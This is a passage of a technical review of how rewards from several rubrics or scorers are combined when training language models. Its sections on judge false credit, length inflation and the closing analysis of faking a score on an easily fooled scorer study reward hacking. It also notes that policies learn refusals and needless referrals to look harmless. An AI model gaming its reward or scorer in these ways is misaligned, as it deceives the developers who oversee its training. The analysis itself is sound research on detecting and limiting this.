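The failure clauses may account for little of this. Without them, the 4B model scored 34.5 on appropriateness, which differs from ProRubric's score by less than ProRubric's own runs varied. However, the automatic filter that removed the clauses missed some. All-or-nothing verdicts don't seem essential either, since a version with four levels of credit per dimension scored 36.3. Giving one overall mark for the original checklist, without rewriting it, also did as well as ProRubric in medicine. None of these methods scores each criterion separately and adds the results.

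### What remains unsolved

ProRubric's appropriateness is still 17 points below the untrained model's. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, since the untrained model gives cautious answers that satisfy few of the detailed criteria. But the supervised model scored far higher on appropriateness than ProRubric with about the same coverage, so the trade-off is avoidable. Supervised training did lower the 4B model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 5.7 points, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged.

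Answers from ProRubric's model still average 9,800 characters, because covering another dimension earns more reward. Judging without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's answer over the trained model's in 80% of decided pairs, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in only 33%.

Models produced all these scores. The researchers compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts on HealthBench criteria with physicians' verdicts. It scored 0.62 on a measure of agreement, and the average physician scored 0.65. On criteria about complex responses, it scored 0.45 and the physicians scored 0.57. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote ProRubric's dimensions, which could have favoured the method, but using another model to write them changed the appropriateness score by less than two points.

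The damage also varies by domain. The next table shows how appropriateness changed in four domains, as measured by four general questions about focus, fit to the user, redundancy and uncertainty instead of the physicians' criteria.

| Domain | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

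Part of the explanation is that a medical response can often earn points by naming something, while many science criteria require a derivation. In science, naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 answers. Adding correct but unrequested material still raised the reward in all four domains, by between 10.8 and 22.7 points. The science rubrics are also much shorter, averaging 7.5 criteria against 27 to 32 elsewhere, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's length. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

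Grouping the original wording also recovered less in science, at most 3.2 points compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten dimensions. The researchers suggest that long lists of demanding requirements overload the judge.

### When the judge gives credit wrongly

Joint groups require a judge to check several things before giving one verdict, which model judges are known to do poorly. In a May 2026 study, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and three stronger judges all refused it. In 36% of them, the response met only part of a criterion. In another 35%, the training judge gave credit for something the response didn't state, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a loose match, such as a related but different concept.

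GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 on HealthBench after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed near that level. A larger policy didn't fix the problem. The share of new credit that was wrong rose by about 25 percentage points during training for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, much as it had for the one with 7 billion.

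Judge errors may also have contributed to the collapse in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. On 27.5% of the physician criteria, Doubao-lite passed the untrained model's answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it. After training with the weighted sum, the two judges disagreed in this way on 44% to 46%. Doubao-lite belongs to the same family as the training judge, so the policy may have learned to write answers that such judges pass too easily. Judge errors can't be the whole cause, because changing only the reward formula also changed the result.

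Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign for developers who can't afford stronger judges. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those responses become when the rubric is removed. The gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without having it in the prompt. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, near the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

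### Criteria that depend on one another

Sometimes a criterion should count only if another one is met. Explaining why the first dose is partial, for example, is worth little if the dose is wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GEAR, which reduces a criterion's credit when one it depends on is not met, instead of requiring a whole group of criteria to be met. Before training, a language model reads each rubric and marks which criteria depend on which.

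Each criterion i starts with the judge's score pᵢ. GEAR then computes an adjusted score qᵢ by multiplying pᵢ by one factor for each criterion j that it depends on:

qᵢ = pᵢ × Πⱼ [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ].

The retention factor λⱼᵢ is the share of criterion i's credit that remains when criterion j fails. It is 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when criterion j determines whether criterion i applies. For example, a penalty for omitting a medical caveat should apply only to responses that give medical advice. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

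In the bicarbonate example, suppose the explanation of the partial dose depends strongly on recommending the right dose. The response that recommends 500 mEq then keeps only 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 points for its explanation, and its reward falls from 0.81 to 3.74/5.3 = 0.71. The response with the right dose still earns 0.74, so it now ranks first. But the response with the wrong dose still earns full credit for every criterion it meets that doesn't depend on the dose, and a longer rubric could include enough such criteria to reverse the ranking again.

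Lv and colleagues trained two models on medical, writing and legal prompts, with three runs per method. Hard gating uses the same dependencies but removes all credit when a required criterion fails.

| Policy | Weighted sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Hard gating probably did worst because it discards too much credit when the judge is unsure. When people had confirmed that the required condition held, hard gating kept only 23% of the credit that should have counted, while GEAR kept 65%. The choice of dependencies also matters. On the medical prompts, GEAR scored 62.9, while randomly rearranged dependencies scored 55.8, slightly below the weighted sum's 56.7. Writing the conditions into the criteria and then adding the scores gave about half of GEAR's improvement.

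These scores use the benchmarks' own rubrics, so they measure something closer to coverage than appropriateness. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred GEAR's in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties, but they were judging how well the responses fitted the rubric, not whether the advice was medically sound. GEAR could therefore improve rubric scores while making answers less appropriate, as the weighted sum did in medicine. Lv and colleagues' experiments don't test for this.

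## What weighted sums cannot select, and training for many weightings at once

Developers who dislike what a weighted sum produces can't always fix it by changing the weights. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help in the medical experiments, and in some cases no weights can help, because some responses never rank first under any weighted sum. This also limits developers who train a separate model for each of many weightings so that they can choose among the results.

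### The Pareto front and its convex part

A response is on the Pareto front if no other response raises one of its scores without lowering another. Suppose a policy can write three responses to a prompt, with these scores on rules A and B:

- the A-only response: (1, 0)
- the B-only response: (0, 1)
- the compromise: (0.4, 0.4)

All three responses are on the front. If rule A has weight w and rule B has weight 1 − w, the A-only response gets a reward of w, the B-only response gets 1 − w, and the compromise gets 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the compromise never comes first. If the reward is instead the minimum of the two rule scores, the compromise wins with 0.4 because the other two responses get 0.

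The convex part of the front contains the responses that score highest under some set of weights. On a graph of the two scores, the compromise lies below the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so it is outside the convex part. If it scored 0.6 on both rules, it would lie above the line, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. Optimisation researchers have known about this limit for decades, and *GaussianPSL* (2025) cites 1997 work by Das and Dennis.

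The same thing happened to response X in the earlier comparison of four responses. X scored 0.6 on preference and on both rules, and it won when responses were ranked by their lowest score. But a policy that wrote Z 70% of the time and Y 30% of the time would average 0.65, 0.635 and 0.74, all higher than X's scores. So whatever the weights, either Z or Y has a higher weighted sum than X.

### Average scores and single responses

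That argument compares X with an average over two responses, and a language model can achieve that average because it samples its responses at random. If it writes the A-only response half the time and the B-only response the other half, it averages 0.5 on each rule and scores higher than the compromise on both.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove the general result that when policies may choose at random, the achievable average scores form a convex shape with flat sides, and every policy on the Pareto front is optimal for some set of positive weights. In that case, a developer who cares only about average scores loses nothing by using a weighted sum. When a policy must always make the same choice in the same situation, however, weighted sums can miss part of the front.

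However, every response from the alternating policy completely fails one of the rules. Whether this matters depends on the task. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies two clients, even though no weights select it. If the owner could alternate between the first two sites and store what they produce, both clients would get more than from the third site. But if a patient's answer leaves out the emergency referral, including it in the next patient's answer does not help the first patient.

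The minimum can therefore give two different results, depending on whether developers apply it to each response or to the averages:

| Policy | Average scores | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A-only | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Half A-only, half B-only | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always the compromise | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Only the last column favours the compromise. Ordinary training uses that column's calculation, because the algorithm computes a reward for each response and maximises the average reward. For a weighted sum, the order of combining and averaging makes no difference, because the average of the sums equals the sum of the averages. *gTLO* (2022) calls the two quantities the expected scalarized return (combine first, then average) and the scalarized expected return (average first, then combine), and notes that multi-objective optimisation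 typically aims for the second.

Choosing a non-linear formula isn't enough if developers apply it to averages. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a related result about long-run averages. If improving one objective while the others stay the same always improves the formula's total, then some mixture of at most K fixed policies is optimal, where K is the number of objectives. With two rules, alternating between two kinds of response can therefore be optimal.

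### Formulas that reach the whole front

Even where weighted sums can reach every point, they may not let developers choose a particular one. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, one action scores (0.2, 0.8) and the other scores (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights, both actions and every mixture of them earn 0.5. With any other weights, one action alone scores highest, so no weights specifically select a 70/30 mixture.

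They recommend Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

max over i of λᵢ(bestᵢ − Vᵢ).

Here Vᵢ is the policy's average score on objective i, bestᵢ is the highest average that any policy achieves on it, and λᵢ is its weight. (The original adds a tiny constant to each shortfall.) If the policy chooses the second action with probability q, its shortfalls are 0.6(1 − q) and 0.6q. The larger weighted shortfall is smallest when the two weighted shortfalls are equal, which happens at q = λ₁ if the weights sum to 1. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the policy therefore chooses the second action 70% of the time and the first 30%.

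With equal weights and equal best scores, minimising the largest shortfall is the same as maximising the lowest score. Like the minimum, the formula selects the compromise only if developers apply it to each response. If they apply it to average scores, with weights of 0.5, the alternating policy has a shortfall of 0.25 and the compromise has 0.3, so the formula selects the alternating policy.

The same choice arises when a task has several steps. Roijers and colleagues consider an agent that earns (0, 3) in one step and (3, 0) in the next, with a target of (3, 3). Its total meets the target, so the shortfall is zero. Applying the formula to each step separately, with equal weights, gives a shortfall of 1.5 per step, or 3 in total. A developer who scores every turn of a conversation has to decide which calculation matches the goal.

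Tchebycheff scalarization is also harder to optimise. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) notes that taking a maximum makes the formula non-smooth, which slows gradient-based training, so researchers often use a smooth approximation.

Results from other fields suggest that the benefit depends on the shape of the front. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found that the smooth version was the most robust of several formulas for reinforcement learning agents with highly non-convex fronts. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) used generative models to search for designs, and four formulas reached the same front quality. *Harmony Harness* (2026) applied Tchebycheff scalarization to the software that surrounds an AI agent. On one benchmark, the front held only two candidates in early generations, and by the last generation one candidate was best on both objectives, leaving no trade-off. None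 of these experiments involved training a language model on rule scores.

### How a KL penalty changes the optimum

Training usually includes a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model, also called the reference policy. With a weighted sum S(y) = w₁s₁(y) + … + wₙsₙ(y), the best policy is then

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(S(y)/β) / Z,

where π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference policy writes response y, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives the same form for a single improvement step, with the current policy in place of the reference.

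Suppose the three responses start out equally likely and β is 0.1. Six evenly spaced weightings give these policies:

| Weight on rule A | A-only | B-only | Compromise | Average score on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 10.7% | 78.7% | 10.7% | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 98.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.99 |
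| 1 | 99.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.00 |

Each weighting now has exactly one best policy, and small changes in the weights no longer cause an abrupt switch from one response to another. But evenly spaced weights still give unevenly spaced results. Four of the six models are within 0.01 of an extreme on rule A, and the middle two are 0.68 apart. A larger β would spread the models more evenly but keep them all closer to the starting model.

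The compromise no longer disappears, but training lowers its share whatever the weights, from 33.3% to at most 15.5%, which it reaches with equal weights. With the minimum as the reward and the same β, its share rises to 96.5%.

The result also depends on the reference policy. If it wrote the compromise 90% of the time and each of the other two responses 5% of the time, the policy trained with equal weights would still write the compromise 77% of the time. A weighted sum can therefore appear to preserve balanced responses when the KL penalty is preserving them, and weakening the penalty would remove them.

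### Rewarded Soups: one policy per reward

Roijers and colleagues give two reasons for wanting a range of policies instead of one. The right weights may be unknown during training, as when a transport system's costs depend on a pollution price that changes daily. People also find it easier to choose among actual outcomes than to set weights for hypothetical trade-offs. The standard approach trains a separate model for each weighting, which takes a lot of compute for language models. Because of the uneven spacing, a coarse grid of weights may also miss most of the useful intermediate policies.

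Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed training only one model per reward. All the models start from the same pretrained network, and each learns to maximise a single reward. The researchers then average the models' parameters:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_Kθ_K,

where θ₁ is the list of parameters of the model trained on the first reward, and the coefficients λ are non-negative and sum to 1. Changing the coefficients produces a new model without further training, and it costs no more to run than any one of the originals.

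A network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters, so there is no obvious reason why this should work. The method relies on two assumptions. The first, called linear mode connectivity, is that the averaged model scores at least as well on every reward as the same weighted average of the original models' scores. For example, if two models score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two rewards, the halfway model must score at least 0.5 on both. The second assumption is that the averaged models cover the whole Pareto front. Rame and colleagues prove that both hold approximately for quadratic rewards under simplifying conditions, which are reasonable when fine-tuning changes the parameters only a little. The first assumption fails for networks trained from scratch.

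The main language experiments used LLaMA-7b, with two reward models for each task. In summarisation, one reward model scored completeness and the other factuality. The models with averaged parameters scored above the straight line between the two specialised models, as the first assumption requires. The line is a meaningful baseline because a developer could reach any point on it by choosing at random which specialised model answers each prompt.

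To test the second assumption, the researchers also trained models on weighted sums of the two rewards. They compared the fronts by measuring the area between each one and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better.

| Task | Averaged parameters | Weighted-sum training |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Captioning images | 0.140 | 0.140 |

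With only two training runs, the averaged models were about 8% worse on news, 1% better on Reddit posts and equal on captions. In image generation, where the two rewards were models of aesthetic taste, the averaged models did better than weighted-sum training. A mixture with 10% or 20% of the second model scored higher than the first model on the first model's own reward.

Averaging models worked less well on some tasks. When the task was locating objects in images, training on small objects made the model worse on large ones. Averaging the models trained on small, medium and large objects only matched the starting model's performance, though weighted-sum training did no better. For a simulated walking robot, a policy trained on an equal mixture of a cautious reward and a risky one slightly outperformed the averaged policies.

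None of this shows that averaging parameters reaches points that weighted sums miss, because the comparisons used weighted-sum training as the benchmark and the paper's guarantee covers only users whose preferences are themselves a weighted sum of the rewards. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that such a sum can't represent every human preference, although averaging improved some image-captioning measures that weren't weighted sums of the training rewards. The comparisons also use average scores, so a halfway model that wrote the A-only response half the time and the B-only response half the time would satisfy the first assumption.

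### Multi-objective DPO: a cheaper run for each weighting

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, without reinforcement learning. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended it to several objectives. For two objectives, the method first trains a reward model r₁ for one of them, such as harmlessness. It then trains the policy on pairs labelled for the other, such as helpfulness, with the loss

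−log σ((β/w₂)D − (w₁/w₂)[r₁(a) − r₁(b)]).

Response a is the one labelled more helpful, and σ is the function used in InstructGPT's loss. D is the change in log π(a) minus the change in log π(b), both relative to the reference policy, so it measures how much training has shifted the policy towards a and away from b.

If the weights are equal and the more helpful response scores 2 points lower for harmlessness, the expression inside σ becomes 2βD + 2. The loss is already low when D is zero, so training pushes the policy less strongly towards that response. If the more helpful response scores 2 points higher for harmlessness, the expression is 2βD − 2, and training pushes the policy more strongly towards it.

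In theory, this loss has the same best policy as weighted-sum training with a KL penalty, but training takes less compute. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours instead of 13.8 for safety, and 9.4 instead of 34.0 for answering long questions. The method still needs a separate run for each weighting, so the six weightings in the safety experiment would take about 24 GPU hours instead of 83.

The resulting fronts were at least as good as those from reinforcement learning. The new method generally did better on helpfulness, while reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a policy can easily learn to be harmless by refusing. Zhou and colleagues also tried averaging the parameters of two DPO models, as in Rewarded Soups, but in the tests with simulated human feedback this did consistently worse than training for each weighting. Automatic evaluators produced all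 the scores. Zhou and colleagues list the reliance on weighted sums as a limitation of the method.

In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) replaces the weights with constraints. The policy maximises one objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds.

### Mixing policies instead of rewards

In July 2026, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, argued that developers should stop combining rewards before training. Their method, PRISM, trains one positive policy for each reward and one negative policy that learns to write responses that fail on any reward. It combines them as

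π(y) ∝ π₁(y)^α₁ × … × π_K(y)^α_K / π₋(y)^γ,

where π₁ to π_K are the positive policies, π₋ is the negative policy, and the weights satisfy α₁ + … + α_K − γ = 1. All the policies share one language model, and a short learned prefix tells it which policy to act as. At each token, the system adds the positive policies' scores for every possible next token, multiplied by their weights, and subtracts the negative policy's. Developers can change the weights after training.

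Mixing the positive policies doesn't by itself reach new points. Each has the form π_ref(y) × exp(ηsₖ(y)), apart from a constant, where η controls how strongly the reward changes the policy. Multiplying such policies adds their exponents, so with γ = 0 the result is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(η[α₁s₁(y) + … + α_Ks_K(y)]).

This is the optimum for a weighted sum of rewards with a KL penalty. (Adding scores token by token only approximates it, because the exact formula applies to whole responses.)

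The negative policy is what makes the method different. It adds a penalty ψ that is large whenever any one reward is low, so the optimum maximises

α₁s₁ + … + α_Ks_K − γψ,

with the KL penalty as before. This total is no longer linear in the scores and can favour the compromise if γ is large enough. For example, if the positive weights are equal and ψ is one minus the lowest score, the compromise earns more than the A-only response only when γ exceeds 1/3. In the experiment on changing the weights after training, γ was 0.05. With two equal positive weights and that γ, the A-only response earns 0.525 before the penalty and the compromise earns 0.42. A penalty between 0 and 1 can then lower the total by at most 0.05, so the compromise would still lose.

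Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with GRPO on summed rewards, GRPO on multiplied rewards, and GDPO. One useful measure is the share of responses that are both correct and well formatted, because it tests each response instead of the averages. These are the results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

| Starting model | Sum | Product | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 6.3% | 9.6% | 8.7% | 28.3% |
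| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21.2% | 11.2% | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.5% | 24.1% | 26.8% | 28.6% |

Most of the large gain for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B comes from formatting. PRISM used the right format in 81% of responses, compared with 17% to 28% for the other methods, but its accuracy was only 2 to 5 points higher. The paper also appears to have an error in its headline gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It gives PRISM's average over three GPQA measures as 58.5, but the three listed values average 47.6. With the lower figure, PRISM's overall lead over GDPO falls from 8.0 points to 2.6.

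These results don't show that PRISM reaches a part of the front that weighted sums miss. A response can be both correct and well formatted, and one that is ranks highest under any positive weights. PRISM may learn the two rewards faster or more reliably, which would still be useful. When the researchers removed the negative policy in a tool-calling experiment, the format score fell by 0.4 points and the two accuracy scores by 1.5 and 0.6 points, so the part of the method that departs from a weighted sum had a small effect.

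On helpfulness and safety, where the objectives are more likely to conflict, PRISM averaged 3.41 on one test set, against 3.26 for the sum and 3.25 for the product. The product also penalises a response with one low score, yet it did no better than the sum. PRISM needs more computation to run because the shared model processes each token once for every reward and once more for the negative policy.

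### Whether one reward is enough

*Scalar reward is not enough* is a reply to *Reward is enough* (2021), in which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue that maximising one reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. The reply shares three authors with the survey by Roijers and colleagues. According to the survey, turning several objectives into one requires choosing a function that combines them and then constructing a problem in which the combined rewards add up over time, and either step can fail.

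The compromise response is evidence against weighted sums but not against single rewards, because the minimum of a response's scores is also a single reward, and training on it selects the compromise. The second step also causes no difficulty when each prompt gets one response and one reward, since there are no rewards to add up over time. It can cause difficulty in longer conversations, as the two-step example shows.

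Rewarding each response separately works less well for goals that concern many responses together. Suppose a developer wants half of a model's stories to end happily. If the reward is the same for both endings, a model that always writes happy endings gets as much reward as one that alternates. If the reward favours one ending, a model that always writes that ending gets more than one that alternates. Sparrow's stereotyping, which appeared only across many conversations, posed a similar problem.

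A single reward also fixes the trade-off before anyone has seen the results. Rewarded Soups and PRISM avoid this by keeping the rewards separate during training, so developers can change the balance afterwards. Multi-objective DPO reduces the compute needed to train for each new balance. All three make it easier to explore the trade-offs that weighted sums can reach, but none has yet been shown to reach the balanced responses that weighted sums miss.

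## Minimum and soft minimum: rewarding the lowest score

Developers can use each response's lowest score as its reward to favour the balanced responses that weighted sums miss. But the other scores don't affect this reward, so the policy learns less from each response, and the reward depends heavily on whichever scorer gives the lowest score, even when that scorer is wrong.

### What a hard minimum ignores

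Suppose a response scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 on three rules, so the minimum gives it a reward of 0.2. Raising the 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.1 to the reward, but raising the 0.7 to 1 or lowering it to 0.3 changes nothing. The reward therefore doesn't penalize a drop in a good score until that score becomes the lowest. With yes-or-no verdicts, the minimum is 1 only if the response passes every test, as with the medical criteria that had to hold jointly.

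This can stop the policy from learning anything from a prompt. If all eight responses score 0.1 on rule C and higher on everything else, they all earn a reward of 0.1, and GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. The policy can't learn the other rules from that prompt until its responses start to differ on rule C.

*Learning Where to Steer* notes that the hard minimum's gradient also jumps wherever two objectives tie for worst. But GRPO and PPO use only the reward's value, so for language models the ties probably matter more than the jumps.

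### The soft minimum

A soft minimum gives most of its weight to the lowest score but some to the others:

R = −(1/β) log[exp(−βr₁) + exp(−βr₂) + … + exp(−βrₙ)].

Here r₁ to rₙ are the scores, and β sets how sharply the formula concentrates on the lowest one. (It is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.) A small increase in score i raises R at the rate

exp(−βrᵢ) / [exp(−βr₁) + … + exp(−βrₙ)].

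These rates sum to 1, and the lowest score has the highest rate. As β grows, that rate approaches 1 and R approaches the hard minimum. As β shrinks towards zero, every rate approaches 1/n, and R approaches the ordinary average minus (log n)/β. The last term is the same for every response, so GRPO cancels it.

The four responses from the first comparison show the transition. The table adds (log 3)/β to each reward to make the rows comparable.

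| β | W | X | Y | Z | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (equal mean) | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.733 | 0.650 | Y |
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.600 | 0.684 | 0.643 | Y |
| 5 | 0.408 | 0.600 | 0.505 | 0.614 | Z |
| 10 | 0.310 | 0.600 | 0.410 | 0.586 | X |
| Very large (minimum) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | X |

Choosing β is therefore also a choice about how much compensation to allow.

A soft minimum also separates responses that tie on their lowest score. The hard minimum gives scores of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) the same reward, while the soft minimum gives the second a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues prove a similar result for average scores. Under certain conditions, the smooth version of Tchebycheff scalarization excludes policies that could improve on one objective without getting worse on the others, while the hard version can allow them.

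GRPO can greatly amplify this tie-breaking. With β = 10, responses scoring (0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9) get rewards that differ by 0.002. If a group contains only these two, dividing by the standard deviation turns the difference into advantages of −1 and +1. The policy can then learn the second rule while it is still failing the first, but noise of 0.002 in the first score could swap the two advantages.

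### Adding the log-probabilities of being good

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives a related formula by defining success as a response that is good on every property, such as being both helpful and harmless. Preference scores don't directly measure whether a response is good, because only the differences between them are meaningful.

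The researchers therefore chose a reference response for each prompt and property, and defined a response as good if a labeler would prefer it to the reference. The margin mᵢ is the response's preference score on property i minus the reference's. A reward model trained with InstructGPT's loss estimates the probability that the response is good on that property as σ(mᵢ).

Now assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement on one property doesn't depend on the judgements on the others. The probability that the response is good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

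R = log σ(m₁) + log σ(m₂) + … + log σ(mₙ).

With a KL penalty of strength 1, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(R), where exp(R) is the probability that the response is good on every property. Ideally, training would give the same result as sampling from the starting model and keeping only the responses that labelers judged good on every property.

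The sum is only an approximation if the judgements are related. If two properties each have a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.81 and the true joint probability is between 0.8 and 0.9. With 23 such properties, the product is 0.09, but the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. Independence is therefore a much stronger assumption for a long list of overlapping rules than for helpfulness and harmlessness.

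Sparrow's reranking formula has almost the same structure. Its logarithm is log σ(p − p̄) plus the average of the log rule scores. The main difference is that Sparrow divides the rules' part by 23, which is why one clear violation lowers the score so little.

### Why gains fade

The derivative of log σ(m) is 1 − σ(m), so the same improvement adds less reward as the margin rises. Suppose a response has a margin of +3 on one property and −1 on another. The next table shows how much reward each formula adds per unit of improvement.

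| Formula | Property at +3 | Property at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of log-sigmoids | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Soft minimum, β = 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Hard minimum | 0 | 1 |

The sum of log-sigmoids therefore rewards improving the weaker property about 15 times as much as improving the stronger one. It differs from a soft minimum when every property is already good. When both scores are +3, the soft minimum still has a gradient of 0.5 for each score, while the sum of log-sigmoids has a gradient of 0.05 for each, so the KL penalty has more influence.

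Wang and colleagues give an example of each effect. In the first, one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. A plain sum of preference scores ranks them equally. With a KL penalty of strength 1, training on the log-sigmoid sum multiplies the likelihood of the balanced response relative to the other by about 1.8. In the second example, one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Training on the raw preference score multiplies the likelihood of the second response relative to the first by about ten, compared with 1.01 after the transformation. A reward model probably can't distinguish such responses reliably, so most of that tenfold change would come from noise.

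Wang and colleagues used PPO. With GRPO, prompts whose responses are already good would lose less of their influence, because GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation and so enlarges small differences among those responses. The weaker property within each response would still get more weight.

### The helpful-and-harmless experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the formula on Anthropic's data, which contains about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each set to train two small reward models with 220 million parameters. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model that they fine-tuned on the preferred responses in the helpfulness data. They then ran PPO for 20,000 steps, using only the helpfulness prompts, and repeated this with KL penalties of different strengths.

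The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw preference scores. The researchers tried nine weightings, and the best gave helpfulness a weight of 0.6 in reinforcement learning and 0.5 in reranking. For the new formula, they adjusted the balance by changing the references instead of the weights. In reranking, both references were the estimated median score of the starting model's responses to the prompt. In reinforcement learning, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile, so that a response had to be more helpful before further gains in helpfulness added less reward.

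A larger reward model, T5-XXL, scored the responses. A response won only if it scored above the starting model's median on both properties. The log-sigmoid sum had a higher win rate than the best weighted sum at every distance from the starting model, and in reranking with up to 191 candidates. The paper plots the win rates but doesn't give exact values.

When the policy stayed close to the starting model, there was little reward hacking to prevent, so Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement there mainly to better balance. Further from the starting model, the weighted-sum policy got worse, while the new policy held up much better. The weighted-sum policy had pushed harmlessness scores very high, even though harmlessness had the smaller weight, and then exploited the helpfulness model to keep the helpfulness score up too.

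The researchers trained policies on one reward at a time and counted how often the policies used common tricks. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores often formatted answers as lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores often told users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Both were much less common with the transformed score. In a helpfulness test, subtracting the reference alone changed nothing, and applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference did worse than the raw score.

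This was good evidence in 2024 that a non-linear combination could beat a tuned weighted sum. But the test covered only two properties and used small models. T5-XXL was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was used to check, so it may have shared some of their errors. The definition of a win also matches what the formula was designed to maximise.

A 2025 follow-up, *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, set the curve by hand. It left helpfulness unchanged and transformed only harmlessness, with a slope of 2 below a threshold and a logarithm above it. For Gemma 2B, a judge model preferred the model trained this way to one trained on a plain sum in 75% of decided comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. The harmlessness figure falls to 61% when ties count as half a win, so more than half the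 comparisons were ties. Removing the steep slope made helpfulness drop sharply because the model often avoided the question, while removing the logarithm changed little. Since the steep slope also gives harmlessness more weight overall, the comparison with an unweighted sum doesn't isolate the effect of the curve's shape.

### The lowest score and the easiest scorer to fool

The "weakest rule" can mean the rule with the lowest score or the one whose scorer is easiest to fool. Using the minimum score as the reward protects against neglecting the lowest-scoring rule but offers much less protection against a faulty scorer.

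Suppose the scorer for rule A is reliable, but the policy can fool the scorer for rule B. The table shows how different changes affect the reward when the response starts with 0.7 on A and 0.4 on B, and when it starts with 0.4 on A and 0.7 on B.

| Change | Sum, B lowest | Minimum, B lowest | Sum, A lowest | Minimum, A lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve A by 0.1 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Improve B by 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
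| Fake B up to 0.9 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Fake B up to 0.9 while A falls by 0.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

When the reward is a sum, faking a higher score on rule B always raises it, and the gain can offset a real loss on rule A. A minimum removes this incentive when A has the lowest score. But when B is lowest, improving A doesn't raise the reward, so if the policy can't easily follow B better, faking B is the only change that does. A sum would still reward real improvement on A.

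The lowest-scoring rule also changes during training. Once the policy has raised A from 0.4 to above 0.7, B becomes the lowest, and faking a high score on B starts to raise the reward. The minimum may therefore only delay this faking. But it limits the gain, because a faked score can't raise the reward above the lowest score on the other rules.

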